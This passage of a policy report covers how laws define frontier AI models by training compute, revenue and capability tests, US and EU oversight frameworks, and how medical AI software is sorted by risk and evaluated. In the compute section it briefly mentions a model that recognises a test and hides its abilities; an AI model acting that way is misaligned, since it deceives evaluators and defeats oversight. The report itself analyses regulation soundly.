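Lawmakers have therefore used proxies for danger, mostly the computing used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the model's test results. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article from August 2026, points out that the resulting laws address catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Rules on how AI is used still cover discrimination and misuse of data.

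### Training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to make it. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, a measure of chip speed.

| Law | Training compute above which extra duties can apply | Revenue condition for the strictest duties |
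|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year |

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta documented in detail in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

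6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half the American one. The formula covers only the main training run. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. A model that the formula puts just below a threshold may therefore be above it.

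Suppose a chip can sustain 400 trillion operations a second. A developer with 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour.

In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "systemic risk" unless its developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

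### Why the states add revenue

New York's law originally had a different second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same definition.

The usual argument for a revenue threshold is that a safety framework costs about as much to write and maintain at a small company as at a large one, so the burden is much heavier for a small developer relative to its size. Revenue is also a rough proxy for exposure, because a company that earns billions from a model probably has many users.

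It is a poor proxy for the hazard, however. The $140 million bill already excludes most small organisations, so the developers that a revenue line spares are mainly start-ups with plenty of investors' money and few customers. If criminals stole a start-up's model, it could do as much damage as one stolen from a giant. These invented cases show how the two conditions interact:

| Model and developer | Training compute | Yearly revenue | EU presumption of systemic risk | Strictest state duties |
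|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship of a large company | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| First model of a rich start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | Yes | No, only lighter ones |
| Small model of a company that has trained nothing larger | 5 × 10²³ | $20 billion | No | No |

Even the strictest state duties are less demanding than a licensing requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

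### How compute loses touch with capability

The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds. The Biden administration first used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group whose projections the Center cites, expects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

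The growing number of models may be justified, since all 200 might be dangerous. The more serious problem is that models with the same abilities can fall on different sides of the threshold, for several reasons.

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed halves every year, a developer could match a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today with one that takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the new model would be exempt in all three states.

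A developer can also build on an existing model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes only about 5 × 10²³ operations. If a small share of those tokens are well-chosen answers from a much larger model, the smaller model can reproduce much of the larger one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Other techniques shrink a large model directly by deleting parameters or storing them less precisely.

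A model's design also affects how much computation its training takes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Its main training run, on 15.5 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under a third of the EU's threshold. Even so, it was one of the strongest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) of its time.

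Finally, newer models do much of their computing when they answer a question. A model can solve problems in an hour that it would get wrong in ten seconds, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

### Why lawmakers use it anyway

A developer has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead, so it knows before training ends roughly how much compute a model will use. EU law can therefore require the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, even if it has not crossed it yet. Capability tests, by contrast, need a model that is at least partly trained, and by then somebody could already have stolen it.

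Training compute is also hard to dispute. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, then compare the result with the invoices. Two auditors with the same records should get similar answers, but nobody has shown this for scores of likelihood and severity. A 20% error matters only for a model close to the threshold, and models often differ by factors of ten or more. A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities also doesn't affect the measurement, because the compute used in training doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests.

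These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but not to assume that a model below the threshold is safe. That assumption will become less reliable as developers learn to build capable models with less compute. The EU's rule handles this better than the states' rules because officials can add a capable model trained with little compute, and developers can argue for removing a weak one trained with a lot.

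### Should the definition move with the frontier?

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISSI, the NIST centre formerly called CAISI, write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. CAISSI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The aim is to reserve the strictest rules for the relatively few models that warrant them and to keep the various laws from diverging.

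EU law already contains part of this idea. It defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. California requires only a yearly reassessment.

A definition based on danger may cover only a few models at first but many more later. Suppose five models can break into a typical hospital's network today. In two years sixty might be able to, while the five newest can do far more. A rule based on the ability to break in would then cover all sixty, while a rule for the most advanced models would cover only the newest five. The hospital would still need protection from the other fifty-five unless its defences had improved.

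A definition that follows the frontier is best for finding new dangers, because nobody knows what the newest models can do. For a known danger, a fixed capability threshold makes more sense, raised only when defences improve. Frequent changes also burden developers, since a model could be exempt when its training starts and regulated when it ends.

### Capability triggers in companies' own frameworks

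Companies already use capability triggers in their frontier safety frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a good framework pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model could be, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level too. If it can't, the company should pause development or deployment.

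For example, a company might decide that once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards must stop expert testers in at least 99% of their attempts. If the model solves 65% and the safeguards stop only 95%, the company has to withhold the model. The levels should include a margin, because a dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly.

Real frameworks are less precise. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber attacks, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI first runs automated tests. If the results suggest that a model may have reached High, specialists can examine it more closely, and an internal advisory group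 makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

The level is described in words, so a test score is evidence that a model has reached it, but not proof. This is useful because a model could reach a fixed score by having seen the questions in training. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company applied its own rule.

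Stelling and colleagues found such discretion in most of the 12 frameworks they scored. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

These private triggers now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that commits to a figure such as 99% takes a greater legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards, so the law may discourage the precision that would make frameworks useful.

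### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who don't sign have to show it by other means. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

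For each risk, the developer builds scenarios of how the model could cause harm, using risk-modelling methods at least as good as the state of the art. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, a cell in a risk matrix or a description in words, so the Code does not require a calculation like SaferAI's.

The developer must also define risk tiers for each of the four risks. These have to meet several conditions:

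- They are based on the model's capabilities, although the developer can add other measures, such as how inclined the model is to misbehave.
- Somebody can measure whether a model has reached them.
- At least one tier is still above the model's current level.

Suppose a developer's cyber tiers begin at 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 85%. The developer then has to describe a higher tier, which probably means finding harder tasks. Under the Code, developers should also estimate when they will pass the highest tier they have reached, so that they can prepare safeguards in time.

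In its acceptance criteria, the developer must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify that method and allow a safety margin for errors in the estimates and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must take further measures, such as improving safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, before going ahead.

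The Code doesn't set tier boundaries or acceptable probabilities, so two developers could put the same model in different tiers and both comply. But both must send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff can compare their explanations and ask why they differ. Officials have no similar opportunity under NIST's framework.

### The White House's unpublished framework

The US government singles out models by their cyber capabilities, but the threshold is secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies on 2 June to develop a classified way to measure AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

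A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for these reviews was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. About a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting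 to settle details, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

The public knows what the White House vetting plan covers only from unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three who said that it covers the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open-weight models. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, which is a reason to examine the closed ones first. But if testers find a danger after release, a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one that people have already downloaded. A review before release would therefore be more valuable for an open model that reached the secret threshold than for a closed one.

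It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews are. 高 reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its best models offline, and that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in its model.

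The secrecy has drawn criticism from left and right. On 9 September, 28 groups, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. After the Protect Democracy Project sued, the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in early December.

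NIST sensibly keeps the questions in its own test programme secret, but it still publishes the tasks and scoring methods. The government could likewise describe the threshold without revealing any test, for example by naming the kind of network a model must be able to break into.

Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they would have no financial interest in the result.

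### The Accord and its dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the companies that agreed to it, regardless of how their models score. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The White House's later list has SpaceX in place of xAI and does not include Microsoft or Amazon.

The signatories promised four layers of control for their frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

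1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The Accord creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that day, according to the statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's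 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The content of the minimum standards is unknown. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, but each could start with a different minimum for the same kind of risk. If one company required its safeguards to stop 99% of expert attacks and another required 80%, auditors could report that both companies' controls were working as intended. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company can meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet tested anything.

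## How is medical AI sorted by risk?

Medical regulators were sorting software into risk tiers long before lawmakers wrote rules for general-purpose models. Their job is easier in one respect, because the maker of a medical product declares its purpose, so an official can ask who will use it, for which illness, and what a mistake would do. Even so, the international, American and European schemes often put the same product in different tiers.

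### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published a grid for medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grid covers software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device. The risk level depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what people will do with the software's information.

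| Patient's condition | Information used to treat or diagnose | Information drives care | Information only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate and often timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. It is serious if mistakes could cause irreversible harm or an unnecessary biopsy, but there is normally time to notice them. Information in the first column leads to action now or soon. Information that "drives" care guides the next test or treatment, and information that "informs" care offers options without prompting quick action.

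Unlike a risk matrix, the grid has no axis for likelihood, so software that is wrong for one patient in ten gets the same level as software that is wrong for one in 10,000. The number of patients exposed doesn't affect the level either.

The columns also overlap. IMDRF puts software that detects a disease in the first column and software that identifies its early signs in the second. A sepsis alert arguably does both, so it could be level IV or level III.

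Another rule treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists. Yet one of IMDRF's own examples, a program that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take, is only level II. Under this rule it would be level III, unless a specialist supports the patients.

In January 2025, IMDRF supplemented the grid with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, which left the levels unchanged. The document lists features that makers should describe before anyone picks a level, including how independently the software acts, whether users can understand its output and how it changes after sale. It also counts indirect harm, such as a bias that makes decisions worse.

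IMDRF recommends sorting software by its inherent risk, before counting safeguards. It found no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting that probability to 1. Suppose that when the sepsis alert stays silent, the nurse also misses the illness 25% of the time, and that 10% of the resulting delays are fatal:

- With the failure probability set to 1, the risk of death is 1 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% per sepsis case.
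- If the alert really misses 4% of cases, the risk is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.1%.

The first figure is 25 times too high, but the maker can't lower it by assuming an optimistic failure rate. That makes it useful for choosing a tier, though not for choosing between two sepsis alerts.

### The three American classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes.

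| Class | Usual review before sale |
|---|---|
| I | None, although general rules on matters such as registration and labelling apply |
| II | The maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and meets any special requirements for that type of device |
| III | The maker must prove safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials, to get the FDA's approval |

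If a product has no equivalent on sale and its risk is low or moderate, its maker can ask for a "De Novo" review, which creates a new device type in class I or II. Makers of later products can then claim equivalence to that product.

In 2024 the FDA used this route to put two AI products in class II. Sepsis ImmunoScore estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps doctors assess suspicious skin lesions. An earlier melanoma device, MelaFind, needed class III approval in 2011. The two skin devices differ in technology and intended users, but melanoma was no less deadly in 2024 than in 2011. A device belongs in class II if general rules and special requirements, such as specified tests and warnings, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. A device's US class therefore depends partly on how well the FDA knows how to control the risk, as well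 as on how severe the harm could be.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has four classes. Rule 11 assigns most software to one of them:

- **Class III** if a decision based on the software's information could cause death or irreversible harm to health.
- **Class IIb** if it could cause serious harm to health or lead to surgery.
- **Class IIa** for other software that informs diagnosis or treatment.
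- **Class I** for everything else.

Software that only monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class.

Makers can certify class I products themselves. Products in the other classes need a check by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health software, explains that notified bodies examine more of the documentation as the class rises. Class III products generally also need a clinical investigation.

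Guidance on the European Commission's website shows how an app's purpose affects its risk class. An app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive is in class I. Such an app for contraception is in class IIb, because a separate rule covers contraceptives.

The same guidance matches IMDRF's level IV to EU class III, level III to class IIb, and levels II and I to class IIa. But the two bodies don't always agree on the level. The EU guidance puts an app that analyses heartbeats to guide a doctor's diagnosis in level III, and so in class IIb. IMDRF's examples put very similar software in level II, which would mean class IIa. Both bodies used the same grid, so the difference comes from how they judged the patient's condition.

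### Three products under three schemes

The table applies each scheme to three products. The skin-lesion detector analyses images and reports whether a lesion looks malignant. The chatbot suggests possible diagnoses to doctors, based on symptoms, records and routine test results.

| Product | IMDRF | United States | EU Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion detector | IV, or III if it only adds to a doctor's other information | Device, class II for a product like DermaSensor | III |
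| Sepsis alert | III or IV | Device, class II for a product like Sepsis ImmunoScore | IIb or III |
| Diagnosis chatbot for doctors | II if it lists options, III if it guides the next step | Possibly no FDA review | IIa if it lists options, otherwise IIb or III |

The EU guidance lists melanoma software as an example of class III. The European Commission issued a new version in June 2025, according to its *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). A marked-up copy from Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, shows that the new version keeps the example.

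The schemes disagree most about the chatbot. IMDRF and the EU classify software by how badly wrong information could harm a patient, which pushes a chatbot that covers every illness, including the deadliest, towards a higher risk tier. Under US law, the first test is whether a doctor can check the advice. If so, the software may not count as a device at all, however ill the patient is.

The EU and the FDA disagree about the skin-lesion detector in a different way. The EU's top class reflects the harm a missed melanoma does to a patient, while the FDA's middle class also reflects what the agency can require of the maker. Neither class measures how often the detector misses a melanoma, so the higher European class doesn't show that the same product is more dangerous in Europe than in the US.

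### A new Rule 11?

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to match IMDRF's categories more closely and keep software with little effect on patients out of high classes. She added that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

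The proposed rule puts software in class I by default and then lists exceptions. One exception puts software for non-serious conditions in class IIa. Software for serious and critical conditions is already in class IIa or above, so COCIR argues that nothing would be left in class I. The sepsis alert would fit two exceptions. The rule's first exception puts software for a critical situation with a risk of death in class III, and another puts software that drives care in a critical situation in class IIb. The stricter class applies, so the alert would be in class III.

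COCIR also thinks makers could choose their own tier by writing that a product "informs" care instead of "driving" it. It would replace that distinction with a test of whether a health professional reviews the output and can reject it. The sepsis alert would drop to class IIa with such oversight and be in class III without it.

An inspector can observe whether a doctor reviews the output, which is an advantage over arguing about what a verb means. But COCIR's members sell this software and would gain from lower risk classes. COCIR also says that oversight reduces residual risk, but the 2025 IMDRF document it cites in support recommends classifying software before counting safeguards. If software is placed in a lower tier because a nurse oversees it, somebody has to check that the nurse has time to do so.

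### What escapes review in the United States

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
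4. The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the sepsis alert as an example of software that remains a device. The alert fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because a nurse facing an emergency has too little time to check the reasoning behind it. The skin-lesion detector fails the first condition because it analyses medical images. A photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was not taken for that purpose, as the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) confirms.

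The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, so it is legally a device. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A later administration could reverse that policy without an act of Congress.

Small changes can bring a product back under review:

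| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA does |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Reads the image itself |
| Estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death during an operation from live measurements |

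The two products in each row can deal with equally serious conditions, but they differ in the kind of data and the time available to check. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the guidance doesn't make clear how far in the future a predicted event must be for the software to avoid review. They also found it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

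The diagnosis chatbot could qualify, because the FDA's examples include a tool that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. But it may not meet the fourth condition, for which the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. A small company that builds its chatbot on another firm's general-purpose model may not know what data that model was trained on.

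Such software is exempt because a trained professional stands between it and the patient. That is reasonable if the professional checks its output. Suppose the chatbot's main suggestion is wrong in 5% of cases, doctors check it properly half the time, and a proper check catches 80% of errors. Doctors then catch 40% of the errors, and 3% of patients still get a wrong diagnosis. The FDA recognises this problem, which it calls automation bias, and treats it as worse in emergencies. But for an exempt product, nobody has to report to the FDA how often doctors check.

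The FDA withdrew an older document on how to evaluate medical software clinically the day after it issued the guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 29 January version of the guidance still lists the withdrawn document among the FDA's existing policies.

Wellness products are the other large exemption. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate other low-risk wellness products. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the agency kept this policy when it replaced its 2019 guidance in January. A wristband that shows a runner's heart rate can be a wellness product, but software that uses the same sensor to warn of a heart attack is a medical device.

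### Chatbots that answer health questions

A patient can ask a general chatbot the same question that a doctor asks the diagnosis chatbot. In the US, the decision-support exemption covers only software for professionals, so software that gives medical recommendations to patients doesn't qualify.

Both the American and the European rules depend on a product's intended purpose. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* explains that a chatbot is a medical device in the EU if it serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring. A company that sells a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice can argue that the assistant has no such purpose. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's new guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots.

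As a result, the scrutiny a system receives is poorly matched to how many people it exposes to harm. Suppose a general chatbot answers 10 million health questions a week and gives dangerous advice in 0.01% of its answers, or 1,000 times a week. A skin-lesion detector that examines 10,000 lesions a week and makes a dangerous error in 1% of them makes 100 such errors. The detector has the higher error rate and needs regulators' permission in both markets, but the chatbot may need none despite making 10 times as many dangerous errors.

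A regulator could argue that medical chatbots are like the books and search engines people have long used to look up symptoms, which nobody reviews as devices. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that explains what a rash is, but weaker for one that asks about the user's own rash, examines a photograph and recommends waiting a week.

Even a declared medical purpose may not settle how a product should be classified. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, has been examining this problem with makers of products built on language models. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* warns that such products may be able to do more than they have been validated to do. A product tested only for summarising notes might still suggest a diagnosis if a doctor asks for one.

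### How the EU's AI Act applies to devices

In the EU, a medical device that contains AI is automatically high-risk under the AI Act if the device rules require an assessment by an outside organisation (a notified body), as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Devices that makers certify themselves may not be high-risk. All three products in the earlier table would probably be in class IIa or above, and so high-risk.

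The device industry spent months trying to change this so that makers could meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI won an exemption in May, after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. However, the Digital Omnibus delayed the start of device makers' high-risk duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

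Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) argues that the device rules could handle most AI problems with better guidance, and that a law covering every kind of product was unsuitable. The law firm concedes that the AI Act deals more explicitly with bias and the quality of training data.

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the Act would apply to them only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke. The proposal was still going through the legislative procedure in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Any product that a new Rule 11 moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it could also leave the AI Act's high-risk group and the duties that come with it.

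Health software can also be high-risk because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients. The Commission's draft guidelines apply this to a system that decides who is seen first in an emergency department, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. Osborne Clarke notes that the guidelines exclude tools for managing medical appointments. The hospital's appointment scheduler would therefore probably not be high-risk on this ground, even in the version that chooses who gets the earliest slots and can delay a cancer diagnosis.

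### Grading risk more finely than a class

A risk class covers a whole product, but a sepsis alert can fail in many ways. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the manufacturer to assess each possible failure separately. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of harm, compares the result with its own acceptability criteria, adds safeguards where necessary and then judges the remaining risk.

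The standard requires makers to set those criteria before they start but lets them choose the limits. Suppose a sepsis alert's misses lead to 10 deaths per 10,000 sepsis cases. A maker that accepts up to 20 can go ahead, while one that accepts only 5 has to improve its product. Both follow the standard. EU law narrows this freedom by requiring makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so even a maker that meets its own generous criterion can't leave out a cheap safeguard.

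The American guide AAMI TIR34971 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It adds hazards that a maker of pumps or scalpels would not consider, such as training data that leaves out some groups of patients, users who trust the software too much, and performance that changes as the software learns. Like ISO 14971, it sets no acceptable rate for these hazards.

The FDA has a different method for AI used to help decide whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. Its draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps. The company defines the question and the AI model's role in answering it, then assesses the model's risk. It plans tests to match that risk, carries them out, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

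Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model identifies low-risk trial participants who can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital. The model's output alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so both factors are high. In another example, a model checks how much liquid is in each vial of a drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer separately tests a sample of vials, so the model has less influence and its risk is medium.

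The FDA's approach resembles IMDRF's grid, with consequence in place of the patient's condition and influence in place of the use of the information. The main difference is that the FDA assesses one decision at a time, so the same model can need heavy testing for one question and light testing for another, whereas a medical device normally carries a single class. But somebody has to repeat the assessment for every new question, and the FDA gives no numerical boundary between medium and high.

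### A tier inside the hospital

Hospitals also need to sort AI by risk, because much of what they use never goes through device review. The White House memorandum of April 2025 on federal agencies' own AI requires this of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the country's largest hospital networks. It lists diagnosing and treating patients among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

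The skin-lesion detector, the sepsis alert and the diagnosis chatbot would therefore all start in the high-impact tier, which requires testing and human oversight. This may be the only formal check on the chatbot, since the FDA might not review it. The VA also knows things that a regulator doesn't, such as how many doctors use the chatbot and how long they spend on each patient.

But AI counts as high-impact only if it is a "principal basis" for a significant decision. The VA's chief AI officer, who can overrule the list, could conclude that the doctor's own judgment is the principal basis and the chatbot merely informs it. Much the same reasoning exempts the chatbot from FDA review, so a chatbot that doctors rarely check could avoid both FDA review and the high-impact label on the assumption that doctors check it.

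## What do measurements of harm from medical AI show?

A medical AI product's risk class does not show how often the product harms people. Researchers have looked for evidence of harm in wrong predictions, recalls, injury reports, unsafe advice and, more rarely, patient outcomes. A selective review of this work, *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), found many ways medical AI can contribute to harm, but no estimate of the harm relative to the amount of use.

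### Epic's sepsis model, then and now

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record software many American hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals often introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

The best-known independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model appeared in 2021 and covered admitted patients. The model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, restates these results.

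Results varied widely between hospitals. The AUROC, a common summary measure, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients and got 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

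The model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some alerts gave them no new information.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that doesn't have this flaw and that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model would find 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

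| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

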